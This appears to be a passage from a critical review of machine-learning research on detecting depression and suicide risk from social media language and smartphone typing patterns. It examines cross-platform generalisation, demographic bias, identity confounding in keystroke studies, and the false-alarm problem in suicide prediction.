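Most published accuracy figures come from testing a model on people very similar to those it was trained on. Both sets of people used the same platform in the same years and usually wrote in the same language, and researchers used the same rule to assign them to the depressed group or the comparison group. A school or clinic would use the model on people who differ in at least some of these ways. Accuracy then usually falls, sometimes to the level of guessing.

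### Why tests within one dataset miss the problem

Cross-validation tests a model only on held-out parts of the dataset it was trained on, so it measures how well the model does on new examples from the same source. It can't detect whether the model relies on some peculiarity of that source, because every part of the dataset shares that peculiarity.

Cross-validation within one dataset does not show how well a model will work on a different group of people. Suppose 60% of the depressed users in a dataset use the word "therapist", compared with 10% of the comparison group. A model that looks only for that word has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and every round of cross-validation will give roughly this figure. On a student wellbeing forum, the word might be used by 60% of students with depression and 50% of those without, which would reduce the AUC to 0.55.

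A cruder error is to include the same people in both the training and the test data. If Ana, the invented user from earlier, has 40 posts in a dataset and a random split puts 30 of them in the training data, the model can learn that posts about her local football club come from a depressed user, and classify her other ten posts correctly for that reason. Splitting the data by participant, which researchers who work with text often call author-disjoint testing, prevents this. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* cites research in which splitting by post instead of by author inflated scores on authorship tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points.

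That study split 286,994 Reddit posts by author and reported an AUC of 0.95 for detecting anxiety. But the control posts, half of the total, had no consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how the study could keep the same person's posts out of both the training and test sets. Even a perfect split by author only tests the model on new people from the same forums, chosen by the same rule.

The study also describes a comparison with clinical interviews as external validation. Of 12 language features, nine differed between groups in the same way on Reddit and in interviews with 35 people. If "in the same way" means in the same direction, coin flips would produce at least nine matches about 7% of the time. The interviewees' groups also came from a depression questionnaire, not a measure of anxiety. A stricter external validation would apply the finished classifier to the interviewees and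 count its errors.

### Tests on other platforms

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested how well they transferred between Twitter and Reddit. They report a "substantial loss" of performance between platforms, and several confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate accuracy.

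More recently, Li and colleagues measured this loss in more detail. They trained eight systems on each of three collections in turn: SWDD (the Chinese Weibo collection), a 2017 Twitter benchmark, and Reddit data from eRisk. They then tested each system on all three without further training. In the table, the first AUC in each cell is the average for seven earlier methods, and the second is for the team's own system.

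| Trained on | Tested on Weibo | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (Chinese) | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Twitter (English) | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.91 |
| Reddit (English) | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.93 |

Across all the combinations, the seven earlier methods averaged 0.82 on the collection they were trained on and 0.69 on the others, but individual methods varied widely around this pattern. One method trained on Twitter scored 0.90 there but 0.46 on Weibo, slightly worse than guessing. Another, also trained on Twitter, scored 0.60 there and 0.82 on Reddit. A method's score on one collection is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing it for another.

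The change of language can't explain all of the loss, because methods trained on English Reddit posts did no better on English tweets than methods trained on Chinese posts. The team's own system lost less than the others, but researchers often tune their own system more carefully than the systems they compare it with. The Reddit column is also imprecise because its test set has only 92 users, about ten of them in the depression group. Even an AUC near 0.9 has a margin of error of around 0.13 with a test set this small.

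Before running these tests, Li and colleagues audited a label in SWDD that records whether each of its 3,711 depressed users had disclosed the condition in their own words. Of the 2,277 users marked "no", 399 had disclosed it. Of the 1,434 marked "yes", 16 had no posts that mentioned depression, anxiety, medication or treatment. About one label in nine was therefore wrong, and the true share may be higher because the team reviewed only users picked out by an initial screen. The audit corrected only the disclosure label. It did not check whether users had depression, and all 3,711 stayed in the depressed group, so the AUCs in the table still measure agreement with proxy labels.

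A second recent test found a larger drop in performance. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four transformers on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The models had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on other posts from the same collection, but only about 0.60 on tweets. On Reddit comments, two models scored about 0.64, and the two that had earlier been trained on the collection the comments came from scored 0.69 and 0.70. The four models classified between 41% and 47% of the tweets correctly, while labelling every tweet "normal" would have been right for 44%.

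However, the platform, the length of the text and the definition of the conditions all changed between training and testing. The Reddit and Twitter collections had labels for emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions: sadness became depression, fear became anxiety and anger became stress. A person annoyed about a late bus would therefore count as a case of stress. The training posts already came from several platforms and averaged 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. The fall from 0.98 to about 0.6 followed all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much a new platform alone would lower performance.

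### Tests in later years

A trained model does not adapt when people start using words differently. Before 2020, few people who wrote "isolation" or "positive" were referring to a virus, so a model trained on posts from those years would have misread many posts from the pandemic. Researchers track a population's mental health by training a classifier on posts from one period and applying it to posts from later weeks or years. Few studies have validated whether the classifier remains accurate on the later posts, according to *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022), mainly because this requires knowing people's condition at many points in time.

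Labels can also become outdated. A person who announces a diagnosis in 2014 may have recovered by 2018, but a dataset can attach the same label to posts from both years. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, note that earlier analyses had not considered how this might keep a model from learning reliable patterns. If a model does worse on later posts, it could be because vocabulary has changed or because some users are no longer depressed, and we can't tell which from declared diagnoses.

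### Race and gender

In the best-known study on race, *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) examined whether the link between depression and language on Facebook differs between Black and White Americans. In the sample as a whole, people with higher depression scores used more words expressing emptiness, despair and self-criticism. When the researchers separated the groups, their model predicted depression relatively well for White participants but barely at all for Black participants, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*.

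First-person pronouns are the most familiar marker in this field. Use of "I" was also associated with depression in White but not Black participants, according to the summary in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*.

Rai and colleagues found no usable pattern even when they trained a model only on Black participants' posts. This suggests that the earlier model did not fail on Black Americans' posts simply because it had learned how White Americans write about depression. Rai told Science News that the team repeated the experiment many times because they suspected they had made a mistake.

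One of the team's suggestions was that depression may not show in Black people's language. De Freitas (2024) replied in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the result may have more to do with Facebook. He argued that posts are public, that many people hide mental illness for fear of being judged, and that Black users who also face racism may have more reason to discuss it only in private. He added that the team had used BERT, an older language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and that Black Americans vary widely in education, income and cultural identity.

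These objections count against a general claim about Black people's language, but they don't make a system that reads public posts work any better. If people keep their distress off Facebook, a model can't detect it from their posts. A stronger language model might detect expressions that BERT missed, which researchers could check by running one on the same posts. A stronger model would not change the pronoun result, because counting "I" requires no understanding of context.

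Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze found something similar on Twitter in their 2021 paper, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*. They used two datasets. The CLPsych data had 475 users who had declared a depression diagnosis and 475 controls. A larger collection, which included some of the same people, had 1,400 in each group. In the CLPsych data, depressed people of colour used first-person pronouns (here both "I" and "we") no more than controls did. In the larger collection, this was true only of men of colour.

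They also compared the demographics of the collections with those expected from surveys of depression and of Twitter's US users. White people and women were over-represented, and Hispanic people were the most under-represented. The training portion of the CLPsych data contained no Hispanic men.

Classifiers trained on these collections did worse for some people of colour, but the group affected differed between collections. In the CLPsych data, the F1 was 0.41 for women of colour, 0.77 for White women and 0.76 for men of colour. In the larger collection, women of colour had the highest F1 of any group, 0.91, and men of colour the lowest, 0.45. This reversal suggests that some of the figures depend on a small number of people. F1 also varies with the share of depressed people in a group, so unequal scores don't prove unequal error rates. But Aguirre and colleagues also measured error rates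 directly and found that they differed between groups.

The users' race and gender are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred both from the text of the tweets instead of asking. Their classifiers were right a little over 80% of the time, and they kept only users whom the classifiers placed with more than 95% confidence. "Men of colour" here means users whose writing strongly resembled the writing the classifiers were trained to label that way, and men of colour who wrote differently would have been left out of the analysis.

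Aguirre and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression. A model that works poorly for these groups could widen that gap by failing to detect their depression.

### Languages other than English

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test across languages. Their system had an AUC of 0.88 on English Reddit posts after training on Chinese posts, and about 0.85 on Chinese posts after training on either English collection. Some of what it learned therefore carried over between languages, though all three collections rely on proxy labels, which may have the same faults.

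Counts of individual words transfer less well to new groups. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person singular pronouns played no important part in its model. The researchers suggest this is because depressed people on Weibo often leave out "I" when it is the subject of a sentence, and because Chinese writers also use first-person pronouns to express closeness to the person they are addressing.

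Korean speakers drop pronouns too. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, which analysed speech instead of posts, found no significant association between "I" and the severity of depression. But all of its participants had bipolar disorder, which the researchers say may also have weakened the link. In either language, a word list translated from English would give weight to "I", which may carry little information about depression.

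### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Training a separate model for each group failed for Black participants in Rai and colleagues' study. This approach can only work if the group's posts contain a pattern to learn.

Aguirre and colleagues tried changing the mix of people in the training data. They resampled the larger collection in three ways: to match each of two national surveys of depression, and to give all four groups equal numbers. The two surveys led to almost the same scores, so the table shows only one of them, known as NESARC:

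| Group | F1, original mix | F1, matched to survey | F1, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Training on equal numbers of people from each group narrowed the gap mostly by making the model worse for everyone else. The score for men of colour rose by 0.03, while the scores for White women and White men each fell by 0.15. Matching the survey's proportions helped men of colour more and lowered the other groups' scores less. Part of the loss comes from having to discard people from the larger groups to balance a fixed collection. In a separate experiment on the CLPsych data, scores for under-represented groups kept improving as the researchers added people from other groups. However, error rates stayed higher for people of colour even when every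 group contributed the same number of people.

Representative recruitment would avoid discarding data, but it does not by itself make a model accurate for the people recruited. In *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019) proposed sampling users so that the cohort resembles the population. When they applied a classifier to such a sample, it estimated more depression among Black and Hispanic people than among White people, contrary to the national surveys that Aguirre and colleagues cite. The classifier or the surveys could be wrong, and finding out would require a questionnaire or interview for at least some of the sample.

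Pall and Yadav tested recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points on the collection the model was trained on, 20 to 23 points on Reddit, and 50 to 54 points on Twitter. Their method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. For example, a model choosing between two categories with raw scores of 4 and 0 would be 98% confident in the first. If T is 4, the scores become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 73%.

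Recalibration reduced the gap by 88% on average but changed the AUC by less than 0.01. Dividing every score by the same number barely changes their order, so a model that ranked people badly before recalibration still does afterward, although its probabilities are less extreme.

The same labelled examples helped more when used for further training. Fine-tuning on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by an average of 0.216. Part of this gain must come from teaching the models that "sadness" now counted as depression, so it probably overstates what a clinic could expect. A clinic would also need diagnoses or questionnaire scores for several hundred local people, which are much harder to get than emotion labels for tweets.

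Another approach is to base the model's decisions on symptoms such as insomnia, which may differ less between platforms than slang does. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) tested models tied to the nine PHQ-9 symptoms on three Reddit datasets. One dataset left out posts from mental health forums, one kept them, and one took its depressed users from a depression forum. The symptom-based models transferred better between datasets.

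Li and colleagues' results support this. Of the seven earlier methods in their comparison, the two from Nguyen and colleagues averaged AUCs of 0.73 and 0.76 on collections they were not trained on, while the other five averaged 0.66. Those five also use symptom scales or clinical knowledge, but less directly, for example to choose which posts a neural network reads.

Comparing people with their own past might avoid many group differences. If one person's share of first-person pronouns is always 7% and another's rises from 4% to 7%, a model that compares people with each other scores them the same at 7%, while a model that uses each person's own baseline flags only the second. The baseline model would miss someone who was already depressed when the record began, and it works only if language changes with the illness. Rai and colleagues' result doesn't rule out such changes in Black users,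 since a marker can fail to distinguish depressed people from others and still track changes within one person.

Researchers have not tested this idea properly. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* came fairly close by following emotion words in people's Facebook and Twitter posts for between 9 days and a year before they completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. But it had only one questionnaire score per person, so it could only compare people with one another. A direct test would have the same people complete the questionnaire every few weeks and check whether their posts change when their scores do.

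## Can typing patterns reveal mood?

Comparing people with their own past requires frequent data, which a phone keyboard can supply. In one eight-week study, participants pressed nearly 10,000 keys a week on average. Small studies of such data have reported impressive results. In one, a model detected depression with 90% accuracy from less than a minute of typing, but the researchers tested it on the same people whose typing they had used to train it. Larger studies have found weak links or none.

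### What a research keyboard records

The BiAffect project at the University of Illinois at Chicago built a replacement phone keyboard to study bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of both depression and mania. The keyboard logs the time of each key press but not which letter it was, though it does identify the backspace key and the space bar. The phone's motion sensor records movement while the person types.

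Researchers use these logs to calculate features such as the following. The last column gives the predictions that Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues made before analysing BiAffect data for *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata* (2018).

| Feature | Definition | Predicted link |
|---|---|---|
| Interkey delay | Time between one key press and the next | Longer with slowed movement or poor concentration |
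| Backspace rate | Backspaces as a share of all key presses | Higher when people correct more errors |
| Autocorrect rate | Autocorrections as a share of all key presses | Higher when people notice fewer errors |
| Phone movement | Average reading of the motion sensor | Higher with agitation |
| Daily rhythm | Similarity between one week's typing hours and the person's usual hours | Lower when sleep changes |

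Many studies also use hold time, which is how long a key is held down. In the BiAffect data used for DeepMood, the median hold time was 85 milliseconds and the median delay between keys was 380 milliseconds. One delay in 20 lasted more than 1.4 seconds.

That dataset also contained the horizontal and vertical distance between successive letter keys. The researchers left out the distances to and from special keys because someone might use them to recover the text. For example, the distance from the space bar would reveal the first letter of a word, and the distances between letters would then reveal the rest. Whether someone can recover the text from keystroke metadata therefore depends on which features the keyboard stores.

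Slowed movement and poor concentration could plausibly affect typing. Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore (2023), in *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker*, note that typing draws on attention, memory, language and fine motor control. Typing does reflect some movement disorders. Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, pooled studies of Parkinson's disease and found that typing patterns detected it with 86% sensitivity and 83% specificity. The evidence on mood is much thinner. The 41 studies they reviewed included 3,791 people with Parkinson's disease but only 374 psychiatric patients, and one of the depression studies compared 11 people to 14 controls.

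The predictions for depression are also less definite than those for Parkinson's disease. Agitation, like slowing, is a symptom of depression, and Zulueta and colleagues expected that it could make typing either faster or slower. Researchers can therefore claim support for the hypothesis if they find a link in either direction.

### How DeepMood works

The best-known result comes from *DeepMood* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), which used data from the BiAffect project. The project gave 40 people identical phones to use as their main phone for eight weeks. The team analysed the 20 who provided at least a week of data: seven with bipolar I disorder, five with the milder bipolar II disorder, and eight with no diagnosis. Participants had a weekly clinical assessment on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a validated measure on which higher scores mean more severe symptoms. This is a better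 standard than the proxy labels used in most social media research.

The researchers divided each person's typing into sessions, which ended when five seconds passed without a key press. They dropped very short sessions and kept 14,613, most of them under a minute long. Each session contains three streams of data:

- hold times, delays and distances for letters and numbers
- the order of special keys, such as backspace and space
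- phone movement along three axes, recorded every 60 milliseconds

The motion sensor produced about 16 times as many readings as the letter and number keys, so simply joining the streams could let movement drown out the typing. The team instead gave each stream its own recurrent network, a GRU that reads the sequence in both directions and condenses it into a short list of numbers. A final layer then fuses the three lists. In the most accurate version, the score for each category (depressed or not) is

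score = Σ_f (u_f · h₁ + a_f) × (v_f · h₂ + b_f) × (w_f · h₃ + c_f)

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the lists from the three streams, and training determines the weights u, v and w and the constants a, b and c. Each value of f is one combination of patterns. Suppose that for one combination, long delays give 2, frequent backspaces give 1.5 and an unsteady phone gives 1. The product is 3. If the phone is steady and its term falls to 0, the product is also 0, however long the delays. The layer can therefore respond to patterns that matter only in combination.

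The team counted a Hamilton score of 8 or more as depression. This version classified 90.31% of the test sessions correctly, compared with 88.68% for a more conventional fusion layer and 72.93% for logistic regression. Versions that used only one stream were 83% accurate with letters and numbers, 80% with phone movement and 63% with special keys.

### Recognising the typist

Cao, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on the first 80% of each person's sessions and tested it on the remaining 20%, so all 20 people were in both sets. They also used the test sessions to choose the size of the network, which may have raised the score slightly.

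A model tested this way can do well without detecting depression at all. In this invented example, each person types at a steady speed that has nothing to do with mood:

| Person | Usual delay between keys | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 ms | Depressed | Depressed |
| Ben | 350 ms | Well | Well |
| Carla | 400 ms | Depressed | Depressed |
| Dev | 450 ms | Well | Depressed |

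A flexible model trained on the first six weeks can learn that delays near 300 and 400 milliseconds go with depression and that delays near 350 and 450 do not. In the last two weeks, it will be right about Ana, Ben and Carla but wrong about Dev, the only one whose condition changed. With ten such people, it would be right 90% of the time despite missing the one who changed. It would also classify a newcomer with a delay of 350 milliseconds as not depressed, because she types like Ben.

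Researchers call this identity confounding. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the relationship between training and test data should match the one expected in clinical use. If a clinic will apply a model to new patients, the model must be tested on people who are not in the training data, which requires splitting the data by participant. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, say that digital health studies commonly put each person's measurements in both the training and test sets.

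Typing is distinctive enough to make this a serious problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Keystroke Behavioral Biometrics for Mobile User Identification via Multi-view Deep Learning*, built a system that identifies phone users from their typing with over 93% accuracy. Three of the DeepMood researchers were on that team. According to *Deep Learning Towards Mobile Applications* (2018), the system used key presses and phone movement, both of which DeepMood also uses.

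Identity confounding would produce two of DeepMood's results. Logistic regression did much worse than the flexible models, and it would also fail in the example above, because no single cut-off separates Ana and Carla from Ben and Dev. Accuracy was reliably at least 87% for people who had contributed more than 400 training sessions. Both results could also arise if depression changes typing in complicated ways that take a lot of data to learn.

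A simple benchmark that gives every test session the person's most common category from training would help to decide between these explanations. Cao, Zheng and colleagues don't report how well this benchmark performs. It could perform well, because the last fifth of an eight-week record covers only about a week and a half, and the eight people without a diagnosis probably scored below 8 throughout.

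Another check is to shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's records the same label. This breaks any real link between behaviour and diagnosis, but a model can still learn which label belongs to each person. If accuracy stays above chance, the model is recognising individuals. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes this check on recordings of children's movements. Classifiers trained and tested on the same children could identify each child perfectly, and the check confirmed that this had inflated their accuracy at detecting autism.

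Splitting the data by participant exposes the error but doesn't stop a model from learning personal habits during training. In a related objection, M. A. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by person leaves an important part of the problem unsolved. DeepMood's split, which puts the same people in the training and test data, would suit a clinic that planned to rate each patient for several weeks and then monitor the same patients. The model would then need to predict better than a clinician who assumed that each patient was the same as before.

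### What personal adjustment adds

*dpMood* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same 20 people and again tested on the last 20% of each person's sessions. The system matches key presses with the phone movements closest in time. Convolutional layers then pick out short patterns, and a recurrent network tracks how these develop over the session. The system estimates the Hamilton score instead of a category.

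It then adjusts the estimate for each person:

s = x × (α sin(βt + γ) + δ)

Here x is the network's output, t is the time in hours since the person's first session, and s is the final score. The sine wave allows for daily or longer cycles. The system learns each person's own α, β, γ and δ from their training sessions. If the wave is flat (α = 0) and x is 10, someone with a δ of 0.2 gets a score of 2 and someone with a δ of 1.5 gets 15, even if they type identically.

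The table shows the typical error in points on the Hamilton scale (the root-mean-square error), averaged over 20 training runs. The full system has two versions, so its results appear as ranges.

| System | All 20 people | 12 people with bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent layers only | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| With the same adjustment for everyone | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| With a personal adjustment | 2.8 | 5.2 |
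| Full dpMood | 2.4 | 3.1 to 3.6 |

Personal adjustment accounts for most of the improvement in the full group, which Huang and colleagues present as evidence for personalised prediction. They also found that the learned values of δ clustered by diagnosis, which suggests that the adjustment partly stores each person's usual level of depression. In the bipolar group, adding the adjustment to the basic system increased the error, and only the full system reduced it. The researchers suggest that healthy people's patterns are easier to learn, but it may also be that healthy people's scores change very little.

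As with DeepMood, the results lack a comparison with a system that ignores typing and predicts each person's average score from the training data. The system also can't make its personal adjustment for a new user until it has some of that person's clinical ratings.

### The BiAffect clinical study

Zulueta and colleagues took a simpler approach, using seven features that a clinician could interpret. They enrolled 19 people with bipolar disorder but analysed only the nine who provided at least four weeks of data. Eight of the nine were women, and eight had frequent mood episodes. Trained staff interviewed them by phone each week, which produced 64 ratings to compare with the previous week's typing.

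Their model was a mixed-effects regression, which gives each person a separate starting level and then adds the contribution of each feature. The typing features accounted for 41% of the variation in depression scores, and the features and starting levels together accounted for 63%. Depression scores were higher in weeks with longer delays, more autocorrections, more typing sessions and higher motion readings. A delay 0.36 seconds longer (one standard deviation) was associated with a score about 2.9 points higher (95% range 0.4 to 5.4).

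The researchers expected people to type less when depressed, but found more typing sessions, which they suggested might reflect loneliness. Backspace rate and daily rhythm had no detectable link with depression. A lower backspace rate was associated with more severe mania, but a later, larger BiAffect study linked mania to a high backspace rate.

Phone movement had the strongest statistical link with depression, but the measure is questionable. A motionless phone should register about 9.8 metres per second squared because of gravity, and movement should raise the long-term average. The weekly averages in this study ranged from 9.07 to 9.99, with a mean of 9.56. Averages below 9.8 point to imperfect sensor calibration. Because each person had a different handset, differences between sensors could explain some of the apparent link with depression.

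Zulueta and colleagues fitted and assessed the model on the same 64 ratings. Because the model used seven features and data from only nine people, some of the 41% is probably due to chance. They acknowledge that the sample was small for such a complex model.

### Larger studies

If slowed movement affects typing, people who report that symptom should type differently. Braund, Bal and colleagues tested this in *Tapping into truth* (2025) with 895 Australian students aged 13 or 14. The students completed an adolescent version of the PHQ-9 and copied a set text on their phones as fast as they could for 30 seconds, pressing 97 keys on average.

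| Comparison | Difference in key presses |
|---|---|
| Slowed or restless movement, per point | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Loss of interest, per point | −2.9 |
| Appetite problems, per point | +4.6 |
| Boys compared with girls | −13 to −15 |
| Right hand only compared with both hands | −14 to −15 |
| Major city compared with inner regional area | +7 to +8 |

The symptom central to the hypothesis had no detectable link with typing speed or the number of key presses. Students with appetite problems typed slightly faster, contrary to the idea that depression slows people down. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, so even the largest possible difference in appetite problems corresponds to about the same difference in key presses as typing with one hand instead of two.

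The test may have missed a real effect. The questionnaire combines slowing and restlessness in a single item, so opposite effects on typing could cancel out. A 30-second race also gives people little chance to pause or lose concentration as they might when writing to a friend.

Short, An and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, studied everyday phone use instead. They recruited patients at 27 American emergency departments after car crashes, assaults and other traumatic events, and analysed data from 1,072 who used Android phones. An app recorded typing and scrolling in all their other apps, and participants answered short surveys about ten kinds of symptom.

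The team calculated 943 measures from each person's phone use. To guard against coincidence, they looked for links with symptoms in half of the data and checked them in the other half. Slower typing was linked to more pain, slower presses of the space bar to more intrusive memories of the trauma, and slower scrolling to more mental fatigue. The correlations ranged in size from about 0.18 to 0.26, so no single measure explained more than about 7% of the variation in a symptom. Depression was one of the ten kinds of symptom studied, but no measure was linked to it in both halves of the data.

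Even these modest correlations may be too high. Before dividing the data, the researchers used all of it to choose the 50 measures most strongly correlated with each kind of symptom, so the second half was not a fully independent check.

### Age, hands, phones and time of day

Typing speed depends on many things besides mood, including age. Moon, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability*, recorded the smartphone typing of 177 healthy Korean adults for an average of 25 weeks. Younger people typed faster and more often. The team estimated the age of people who were not in the training data with an average error of about 3.7 years. Typing therefore contains information that carries over to new people, but a model could detect age instead of illness if the depressed group is older. In the DeepMood and dpMood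 data, the five people with bipolar II disorder averaged 52 years old, compared with 46 for the other groups.

The results from Australian schools show how much it matters whether someone types with one hand or two. Researchers can ask people which they do, but the same person may type with both thumbs on the sofa and with one while holding a handrail on a bus. If people go out less when they are depressed, their typing could change for this reason alone.

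Typing data can also differ because of the phone. Short and colleagues excluded iPhone users because they could opt out of keystroke recording. The Android users were on average seven years older than the iPhone users and less likely to be women. A model trained on both kinds of phone could mistake differences between devices for differences between people, or the reverse. BiAffect avoided this by giving everyone the same phone, but people had to get used to it. Moon and colleagues discarded the first week of data because participants were still adapting to the new keyboard.

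Huang and colleagues found that typing speed was fairly stable from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and much slower around midnight. Someone with insomnia who sends more messages at night would therefore have a slower weekly average, even if their daytime typing speed hadn't changed. The slower average could still be a useful sign of poor sleep, but it would not be evidence of slowed movement. Starting a night job would also produce much the same pattern. Comparing typing speed at each hour with speed at the same hour in earlier weeks would remove some of this effect.

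### Tracking change within one person

Typing speed, like the use of first-person pronouns, could track changes within one person even if it didn't distinguish depressed people from others. If depression made everyone type 10% slower than usual, a system with a record of each person's normal speed could detect the change, even if normal speeds varied between people by much more than that.

There is some evidence that typing patterns can reveal mood. Braund and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues that used smartphone typing data collected by a company called Mindstrong. People typed more slowly when their own depressive symptoms were worse, but people with more symptoms did not type more slowly than people with fewer. Zulueta and colleagues' regression gives each person a separate starting level, but its estimate for typing delay still mixes differences between people with changes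 within each person over time.

The trauma study tested change on a larger scale and found very weak links between changes in typing and changes in symptoms, with correlations of at most 0.10. Short and colleagues then used the typing measures to predict whether each person's symptoms would get worse between the first week and six months later. For pain, sensitivity ranged from 36% to 46% and specificity from 54% to 65%. The two figures added up to between 95% and 105%, close to the 100% expected from a coin toss. The results for other symptoms were little better.

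Short and colleagues suggest that the typing measures might still help with initial screening, because 75% to 79% of people not flagged for worsening pain, depending on the measure, did not get worse. But 77% of all participants in that analysis did not get worse, so the absence of a flag provided almost no information. The researchers accept that typing measures may not be enough on their own and propose combining them with other data.

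These results don't rule out a link between typing and mood in bipolar disorder, where changes can be much larger than in most people recovering from an accident. But in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found only four typing studies among the 57 they reviewed, and all four used BiAffect. None of the predictive models in the review, typing-based or not, had been externally validated. The review repeats DeepMood's 90% accuracy without mentioning that the same people were in the training and test data.

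A convincing test would follow a few hundred people through several changes of mood, with frequent clinical ratings. Researchers would check whether typing predicts a person's next rating better than their last rating does, and would report results separately for the weeks when mood changed. Otherwise, a model could score well by predicting that everyone's mood will stay the same.

Companies went ahead without such a test. Mindstrong's app, which Short and colleagues list as "SonderMind; formerly Mindstrong", supplied the data for both Yang and colleagues' study and the trauma study. Kutcher and colleagues write that studies of remote monitoring in bipolar disorder have yet to show a significant improvement in patients' outcomes.

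## How well can suicide risk be predicted, and how many alarms would be false?

Most models described as predicting "suicide risk" from social media estimate how a reader would rate someone's posts. Some estimate how the person would answer a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Researchers have tested very few against suicide attempts. Death by suicide is so rare that even a very accurate model would raise hundreds of false alarms for each correct one.

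### Models that reproduce a rating

*CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchmark that several later studies have reused. Crowd workers read the posts of 621 Reddit users in SuicideWatch, a forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts or worried about someone else. They rated each user's risk as none (159 users), low (63), moderate (141) or severe (258). "Severe" meant that the rater believed the person was at high risk of attempting suicide in the near future. Nobody knows how many of those 258 people attempted suicide, and Zirikly and colleagues acknowledge the lack of outcome data as a limitation.

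The ratings came from an earlier project, *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018), in which experts also rated users. The experts agreed well with one another (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although this doesn't mean their forecasts were correct. The crowd workers agreed less well (0.55). The organisers of the 2019 task still used the crowd's ratings for testing as well as training, partly because crowd ratings would be easier to collect again.

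Fifteen teams took part. In the task that used only SuicideWatch posts, the winner's F1, averaged over the four ratings, was 0.48. Scores for simpler distinctions look much better, but so do the scores of an imaginary system that flags everyone, which follow from the make-up of the test set:

| Posts used | Distinction | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuicideWatch | Any risk or none | 0.92 | 0.85 |
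| SuicideWatch | Moderate or severe, or lower | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Other forums | Any risk or none | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Other forums | Moderate or severe, or lower | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The last two rows come from a task that imitates screening. The systems used only posts from outside SuicideWatch and other mental health forums, and half of the test users had never posted in SuicideWatch. On a real platform, the share of people at risk would be far smaller than in this test. Zirikly and colleagues noticed that some false alarms involved users asking for advice about a friend or relative.

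Results in this field depend heavily on what counts as the right answer, as they do for depression. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 studies of models that used psychological information such as emotion words or signs of loneliness. Four of the studies illustrate the range:

| Tested against | Data | AUC |
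|---|---|---|
| Labels on individual texts | 57,306 texts, about half labelled suicidal | 0.995 |
| Survey answers about current suicidal thoughts | 142 Instagram users | 0.76 |
| A validated suicide risk scale | Images posted by 841 users | 0.72 |
| Another validated scale | 117 Weibo users who had posted about suicide | 0.61 |

García-Martínez and colleagues judged 13 of the 18 studies to be at high risk of bias and the other five at unclear risk. Common faults included small samples, no independent validation and poor separation of training data from test data. They warn against treating such results as predictions of attempts or deaths.

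### Models tested against a questionnaire

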